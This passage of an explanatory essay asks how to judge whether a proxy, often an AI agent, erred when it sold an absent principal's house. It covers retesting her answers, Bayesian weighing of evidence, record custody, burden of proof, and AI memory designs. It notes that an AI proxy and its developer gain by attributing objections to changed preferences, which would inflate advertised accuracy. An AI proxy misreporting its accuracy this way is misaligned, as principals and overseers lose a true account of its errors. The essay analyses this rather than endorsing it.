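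These corrections all assume that people disagree with themselves only because their answers are unsteady. Park and colleagues list drift in what the questions measure as another possible cause. If participants' views changed between the two surveys, the change lowered their self-agreement, even though a simulation scored on the first survey did not have to predict it. Dividing by self-agreement would then inflate the simulation's score.

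Real change is probably a small problem over two weeks. Park and colleagues compared their retest with the General Social Survey's panels, whose waves were two years apart. For 108 of 131 questions, participants' two-week consistency was higher than the reliability estimated from those panels. The 20.5% disagreement is also no higher than the rate PPC Land reports for repeats within a single survey, though the questions were different. Participants' memory of their first answers could also have raised the agreement, so these comparisons don't prove that nobody changed.

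Over fourteen months, dividing a proxy's accuracy by its principals' self-agreement would be a serious mistake. In the group with $F = 0.308$, members gave the same answer before and after the absence 69.2% of the time. Suppose a proxy matches 72% of the answers they would have given at decision time. Dividing 0.72 by 0.692 gives an impossible accuracy of 104%. Using the 10% slip rate instead gives a corrected accuracy of 77.5%.

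So a fair correction needs repeated answers from about the same date as the wishes used as ground truth. The answers should be far enough apart that people have forgotten their exact words, yet close enough that few have changed their preferences. If a proxy's task is to predict what someone will say in two weeks, two-week agreement is a reasonable comparison, though not an upper limit on the proxy's accuracy, because anyone relying on the old answer faces the same drift.

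Accuracy on survey questions also doesn't carry over to every kind of decision. In economic games with real money, none of the simulations that relied on prompting came closer to participants' choices than the sample average did, even with the interviews. (Three of the researchers later founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before founding it.)

### How to question a returned principal

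Ana will remember being asked about her house, unlike the participants who saw dozens of similar kidney patients. If someone repeats the question word for word the next morning, she will probably repeat her answer even if it was a slip, so the questioning needs some planning.

1. Ask her once, soon after she returns, with the options and the facts of the offer in front of her. Write down her exact answer and how sure she is. Don't argue with her or mention what she said before she left.
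2. Ask again after a week or two, when the first shock has passed. If she has learned something new in the meantime, such as a change in house prices, write that down too.
3. Change the wording and the order of the options, but keep the offer the same. "Would you have accepted $400,000?" can become "Would you have turned down $400,000 to keep the house?"
4. Add related questions with answers that should fit together. Ask for the lowest price she would have accepted, whether she would have preferred a tenant, and whether she would buy the house back today for what the buyer paid.

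The lowest price she would have accepted is especially useful because it shows how close the decision was. If it was $410,000, it isn't surprising that her answers about $400,000 vary, and neither answer is strong evidence of whether the proxy understood her. If it was $700,000, a single answer of "sell" at $400,000 was probably a slip.

Different patterns of answers suggest different explanations.

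| Ana's answers over several weeks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Keep" every time, and the related answers agree | She has a steady wish now, which may be old or new |
| "Keep" or "sell", depending on the wording | Unsteady answers |
| "Sell" at first, then "keep" every time | A change since her return, or a slip the first time |
| "Keep" every time, but she wouldn't buy the house back for the same price | She may dislike how the proxy acted, or may have grown used to living without the house |

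Repeating a question to test whether an answer is steady can also make the answer steadier. By the fourth time Ana says "I'd have kept it", she may be defending an answer she has already given to her sister, her lawyer and the proxy. In the kidney study, the steadier participants came to rely more on a single fact as the sessions went on. This is a faint hint of a similar effect, but the study didn't test whether repetition made their answers steadier.

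If Ana's confidence rises from six out of ten to ten without new facts, and she can't explain why, her answer has probably hardened. Another warning sign is that she first gives three reasons, some in favour of selling, and later gives only one. Her answers to the related questions can also help reveal hardening, because they may not have changed along with her main answer.

Her later answers therefore deserve no extra weight just because she sounds surer. Asking her three or four times, well spaced, is probably enough, and ideally the person asking has no stake in her answer. If her answers still split evenly, she should be recorded as having no steady wish about the sale, and nobody should blame the proxy based on her last answer.

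## Reaching a verdict from several kinds of evidence

Even if Ana's answer is steady, her records or her reasons may point the other way. Bayes' rule is a way to combine them. We start with a probability for each explanation and estimate how often each piece of evidence would turn up if that explanation were true. We then multiply these figures together and rescale the products so that they add up to one:

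$$P(h \mid e_1,e_2,e_3) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e_1 \mid h)\,P(e_2 \mid h)\,P(e_3 \mid h)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(e_1 \mid k)\,P(e_2 \mid k)\,P(e_3 \mid k)}$$

Here $h$ is one explanation, $e_1$ to $e_3$ are the pieces of evidence, and the sum runs over all the explanations.

If new facts can't account for Ana's objection, the remaining explanations are proxy error, a change in her preference after the sale, and an unsteady answer from someone who would usually approve. Proxy error includes the case where she turned against selling in month five and the proxy missed it. All the inputs in this table are assumptions, not findings from a study.

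| | Proxy error | Later change | Unsteady answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (assumed) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Her record favours selling (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Her reason is an event after the sale (assumed) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| She repeats her answer twice (assumed) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product of the four figures | 0.0192 | 0.1536 | 0.0126 |
| Result | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

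The 0.2 for the record assumes that Ana wrote it shortly before the sale, when someone who wanted to keep the house would seldom have written "sell". The figure is 0.7 if her objection is only a slip, because she then probably did want to sell. Her reason for objecting might be a winter in hostels after month eight. If that winter changed her mind, she will often say so, but she might also mention it if she had wanted to keep the house all along, because it is fresh in her memory.

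Now suppose the record favours keeping the house, with assumed likelihoods of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and nothing else changes. The probabilities become 0.64 for proxy error, 0.32 for later change and 0.04 for an unsteady answer. The evidence now favours error over later change by two to one, whereas with the "sell" record it favoured later change by eight to one. Changing the record therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 16, while her reason shifts them only by a factor of two. Her repeated answers make an unsteady answer much less likely, but they don't help distinguish error from later change.

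The 83% holds up fairly well if we vary the inputs. If the record dates from Ana's departure, the 0.2 should be higher, because she had longer to change her mind before the sale. Raising it to 0.5 increases the chance of proxy error from 10% to 22%. Someone who starts at 0.6 for error and 0.2 for later change still ends with 65% for later change. The 64% is more fragile, because anyone who starts by thinking that later change is more than twice as likely as error will reach the opposite conclusion.

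### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the figures assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know which explanation is true. This assumption fails if Ana reads the record before she gives her reason. She may then mention the hostels to explain the "sell" above her signature, even if the record is wrong. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly defended answers they had never given.

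If reading the record makes her equally likely to mention the hostels under all three explanations, say with probability 0.6, her reason no longer helps us choose between them. The chance of proxy error then rises from 10% to 18%, and the chance of later change falls from 83% to 71%.

Counting the same evidence twice makes the result too confident. Suppose that, besides Ana's letter, the proxy has a note that says "sell", which it wrote while reading the letter. If we treat the note as a second record with the same likelihoods, the chance of error falls from 10% to 3%, although we have learned nothing.

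To avoid this, the person judging the case can ask how likely each item was, given the explanation and everything already counted. The note was almost certain to read "sell" once the letter did, so its likelihood is close to 1 under every explanation and it hardly changes the result. When the overlap between two items is too hard to judge, using only the better one is safer.

### An order of work

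Before anyone questions Ana, somebody should copy all the records, including the proxy's own notes. The person judging should also write down the starting probabilities and likelihoods, since they may be tempted to adjust them after seeing the evidence.

1. Screen out new facts. List what has come to light since month eight, and ask Ana to judge the offer as it stood then. If she would have accepted it, her objection comes from hindsight, and there is no need to choose between error and change. This comes first because none of the explanations in the table covers hindsight, so the calculation would wrongly blame one of them.
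2. Take her answer and her reason before she sees any record. Nobody can undo the effect of showing her a file, whereas the file will still be there next week.
3. Compare the records with the proxy's decision and with her present answer. This comes before testing her reasons because the records help to date them. A clear letter from the week of the sale may settle the matter. The investigator shouldn't show her the records yet.
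4. Test her reasons. Find out when she stayed in the hostels and whether she cared about a settled home before then.
5. Ask her again, with different wording and a week or two between questions. This is the slowest step, and it can harden her answer, so it makes sense to skip it if the earlier steps have settled the case. Show her the records after her last answer and let her comment on them.
6. Judge. By leaving this until the end, the investigator is less likely to read every later item as support for a first impression.

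Urgent decisions can't wait for the investigation to finish. If Ana has one day left to withdraw from the sale, she should decide today whether to withdraw, and the investigation can continue afterwards.

### What each side gains

A proxy gains by attributing the disagreement to a change in the principal's preferences, while the principal gains by attributing it to the proxy's error. When the proxy is an AI agent, its developer also gains from attributing it to changed preferences, because every error lowers the accuracy the developer can advertise.

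According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, buyers rarely specify every detail when they let an AI agent shop for them, so someone who later regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. American credit card rules also let consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. This gives a buyer who merely dislikes the agent's choice a reason to describe it as one of those problems.

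Goodwin is advising payment companies and merchants on their defence, so it pays more attention to buyers' motives than to platforms'. But its example shows how a buyer can be right. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated preferences but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Hardly anyone wants a connection they might miss, though a platform might call the complaint a change of mind.

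According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, a question to settle first in such disputes is whether the agent acted within the authority the consumer gave it. That question may favor the proxy, since a sale can be within its authority and still not be what Ana wanted.

### Who should hold the records

There is a good case for the proxy, because it writes most of the records and needs them to act, and an AI agent's logs may contain details that nobody else has. Goodwin notes that Visa requires companies offering payments by AI agents to preserve records. The case for Ana is that the records are about her private life, and she should be able to see, correct and delete them.

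Each side can gain by losing a record. In the worked example, losing the only letter lowers the chance of proxy error from 64% to 31% if the letter reads "keep", and raises it from 10% to 31% if it reads "sell". An outsider with no stake in the sale has no incentive to lose records, though Ana would have to trust another person with her private papers.

A digital signature makes changes to a record detectable, and if both sides have a copy, neither can make the record disappear. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, a user who wants an agent to buy something while she is away signs an "Intent Mandate". It can include what she wants to buy, a plain-language statement of how the agent understood her request, and an expiry date. Merchants can use the mandate as evidence in a dispute.

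A mandate can go out of date, like any instruction the principal gives on leaving, but its expiry date limits how old it can be when the proxy acts on it.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with judging disputes fairly. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents that erases a fact's present and past values when the user asks it to forget them, keeping only a marker that a deletion took place. This protects the user's privacy, but someone judging a dispute would know only that an entry had existed, not what it said. Ana should ordinarily be free to delete what she likes, but if she deletes the entry about the house after complaining about the sale, it seems fair to count the missing entry against her.

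### Who should judge

Ana has the strongest claim to decide in one respect, because only she can consult her feelings and she has to live with the result. The proxy knows best what it knew and why it acted. If it belongs to a company with thousands of small complaints, letting the company decide is also cheap. But Ana and the proxy's side both have a stake in the verdict, and even honest people can persuade themselves that the answer that suits them is right.

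A neutral person is therefore the best judge of a dispute over a house. Ana's sister knows Ana well and could give evidence, but she would be a poor judge if she had hoped to live there. A dispute over a carton of eggs isn't worth investigating, so the company could refund the money without deciding who was right. It shouldn't count the refund as proof of an error.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

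The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose there is no record and Ana's reason fits every explanation equally well, but she repeats her answer twice. With the same starting figures, proxy error and later change each have a probability of 46%, and an unsteady answer has a probability of 9%. Ana loses if she has to prove an error, while a proxy that has to prove it didn't make one has a slightly better case, at 54%.

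The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the proxy is that it had the power to act and could record what it did, while Ana couldn't watch it. If she had to prove an error, a proxy with poor records would be better off than one with good records that revealed a mistake.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on Ana is that she is making the accusation, and the proxy can't easily prove what was in her mind. She also knows how the sale turned out. If a proxy lost every undecided dispute, sensible people would refuse to act as one or refuse to sell anything.

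Splitting the burden of proof answers most of both arguments. The proxy should first have to produce its records and show what it checked. If it does, Ana should have to show that an error was more likely than not. If the proxy could easily have kept a record and didn't, that should count against it. This would be harsh on a neighbour who was doing Ana a favour, so the record-keeping standard should depend on whether the proxy is a professional.

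American payment law puts much of the risk on users in disputes with their banks. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the law presumes that the agent's electronic transfers are authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. This makes some sense for a bank, because it can't see what the user told the agent. The agent's provider can see this, so it has a weaker case for the same presumption. Goodwin thinks the statutes leave a gap for disputes between users and providers, and that the outcome will depend on the facts and on what records exist.

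A refund is weak evidence of whether the proxy erred, because the party that pays for it may have had no part in the misunderstanding. In a credit card dispute, for example, the merchant often bears the loss even though it neither misread the buyer nor changed its mind.

### When the evidence stays divided

The evidence will leave some cases undecided. Even then, the proxy should follow Ana's present wishes from now on, regardless of when she formed them, unless she had bound herself in advance against a change of mind. If she is still wavering, the proxy should choose the option she could most easily reverse.

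Scoring the proxy is harder. Suppose it has made 100 decisions and principals approved of 74. The judge attributes ten of the 26 objections to proxy error and six to later changes in preference or unsteady answers. The other ten are undecided, each with a 50% chance of being a proxy error. For simplicity, this example counts all the approved decisions as right, though a few probably weren't.

| Treatment of the ten undecided cases | Proxy's accuracy |
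|---|---|
| All count as errors | 80% |
| Each counts as half an error | 85% |
| Left out of the score | 89% |
| None counts as an error | 90% |

Leaving out the undecided cases makes the proxy look better than it probably is, because the principal objected in every one of them. It also rewards a proxy that makes a bad case hard to judge. Giving these cases fractional weights is therefore better when there are many disputes and the probabilities have some basis. When there are only one or two disputes and the probabilities are rough guesses, leaving the cases out and stating how many there were is more honest.

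Finally, the proxy should record the dispute, with both sides' accounts and the evidence. Most AI memory systems would force a choice between the two accounts, but *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes one with separate labels for changed, wrong and disputed values. It marks an old value "superseded" if it was true at the time but has been replaced, and "contradicted" if it was wrong. When two values conflict and nothing shows which is right, it marks the current one "contested" and keeps the other as an alternative.

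Qin and Lu tested this with 140 pairs of conflicting reports about where a household object was. The system recorded both locations every time, and after a later check resolved the conflict, it gave the right location in 97.9% of cases. A memory that kept the reports without labels was right in 57.1%. In another test, a user retracted a mistaken update without repeating the original value. The system always recovered that value, while a version that deleted old values never did.

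Somebody can check where an object is, but people may never find out what Ana wanted in month eight. Her case also needs two entries, because what she wanted then is contested and what she wants now isn't. If the system had only one entry for "Ana's wishes about the house" and marked it contested, it would go on treating "sell" as the current value until somebody settled the dispute.

### When an AI proxy treats every complaint as an error

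AI developers often learn from complaints. *DRIFT* (2025) trains language models on real conversations, using answers that displeased users as examples of what to avoid. This is sensible when someone complains a few seconds after reading an answer, because their preferences have hardly had time to change, but it is much riskier when the complaint comes six months after the decision.

In the earlier group of a hundred principals whose proxies are right 90% of the time, an AI proxy that treats all 26 objections as evidence of its errors will learn 8 true corrections and 18 false ones, which come from principals whose preferences have changed. It will also estimate its accuracy at 74% instead of 90%.

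The false corrections change the proxy's memory of month eight from Ana wanting to sell the house to Ana wanting to keep it. Her recorded past wishes now match her present ones, so she appears never to have changed her mind. If she disputes another decision from the same months, the proxy will compare it with the altered record and conclude that it made another error.

The proxy may also learn the wrong lesson about other people. Ana told the proxy to sell when she left, but according to the altered record, she didn't mean it. After enough such cases, the proxy will start to distrust clear instructions from people who do mean them.

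The damage can spread to other memories. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) points out that a system may correctly decide to revise its memory and then change the wrong entry. It tests memory over a series of updates, each starting from the result of the last, to see whether errors build up. A mistaken lesson about Ana's house could lead the proxy to revise what it believes about her pension.

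Systems that store preferences without dates are especially likely to mistake a new preference for an old one. The data-sharing system in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* stores each earlier decision as a request and a judgement, with no date. A "keep" that came from Ana's complaint would look just like one she had given before she left.

### Methods that expect preferences to change

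Some training methods do use dates. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, train language models on comparisons in which people preferred one answer to another. They point out that if training ignores dates, a changed preference looks like a labelling mistake. Their remedy gives a comparison from time $t$ the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If we count in months, with $T = 14$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a comparison from month thirteen has full weight, one from month eight has a weight of 0.59, and one from month one has 0.28.

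This weighting suits a proxy that has to decide something for Ana today. It is wrong for judging the sale, because it gives more weight to what she said in month thirteen than to what she said in month eight. A proxy reconstructing her wishes in month eight should give the most weight to what she said then, and less to evidence further from that month in either direction. The date on the complaint also matters, because filing Ana's "keep" under month fourteen teaches the proxy something true about her present wishes, while filing it under month eight may teach it something false about her past ones.

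Other methods try to detect a change as it happens. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) predicts how well a user will like each of several answers, shows one, and compares the user's rating with the prediction. If the gap is larger than that user's recent average, the system becomes less confident about similar answers and more willing to try alternatives. It stays confident about everything else, so a user who starts to prefer longer answers doesn't have to teach it again that they care about accuracy.

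They tested the system on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and simulated changed preferences by reversing some users' ratings. With half the users reversed, the system received an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that learned from new ratings but never deliberately tried alternatives received 0.601, and one that had stopped learning received 0.541. When no ratings were reversed, the system did about as well as the version that never deliberately tried alternatives.

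The reason a prediction failed hardly matters for choosing the next answer. But a large gap can equally come from an old misunderstanding or a bad mood, and the system reacted this way in about 40% of interactions, so its reaction can't serve as a test of whether Ana has changed. The system also gained almost nothing for users whose ratings it had predicted badly before the reversal, and these users are the closest parallel to a principal whom the proxy never understood.

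All these systems depend on feedback, which an absent principal does not give. *PREFER* (2026), which learns what people want from summaries of reviews, adapts to a simulated change in preference with a lag because it receives feedback only after each interaction.

### Giving a complaint two dates

A better memory would record both when Ana complained and which date her complaint is about. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that records when each fact was true and when the system recorded it, and never physically removes old versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to query such a store for what the agent knew on one date about the state of things on another. If the stored facts are Ana's wishes, queries with different pairs of dates answer different questions.

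| Question | Date of Ana's wishes | Use what the proxy knew by |
|---|---|---|
| Was the sale accurate? | Month eight | Now |
| Was it reasonable? | Month eight | Month eight |
| What should the proxy do next? | Now | Now |

(Reasonableness also depends on what a proper check would have revealed.)

Such stores are harder to maintain, because they keep growing and somebody still has to supply the dates. Islam and colleagues simplify by assuming that a fact became true when somebody first stated it. If Ana says in month fourteen, "I gave up on selling in month five", their system would date the change to month fourteen, and the sale would look correct. The system also ranks a user's own statements above documents and the agent's guesses, so her complaint would replace the old entry from that day onwards. A system like this records every complaint as a later change, which is the opposite mistake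 to that of a system that treats every complaint as an error to learn from.

When the date is in dispute, the proxy should store a probability for each answer instead of choosing one answer. In the worked example with the "sell" record, it would file "keep" under month fourteen as Ana's present wish. Under month eight, it would file "sell" at 90% and "keep" at 10%, since she would have agreed to the sale then if either later change or an unsteady answer explains the disagreement. If her "keep" letter then turned up, the proxy could update the month-eight entry without changing her present wish.

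The proxy must also decide whether to draw a general rule from the complaint. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections of AI agents into lasting rules, but leaves a rule inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear. On one set of tasks with a GPT-5.6 model, the system violated users' preferences 34.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the next best method. The simulated users worked from written preference profiles, so we learn little about people who change their minds. Leaving unclear rules inactive still seems a good default for Ana's complaint. "I'd have kept that house" might mean that she never wants to sell a home, or only that she misses this garden, and the proxy can now ask her which she meant.
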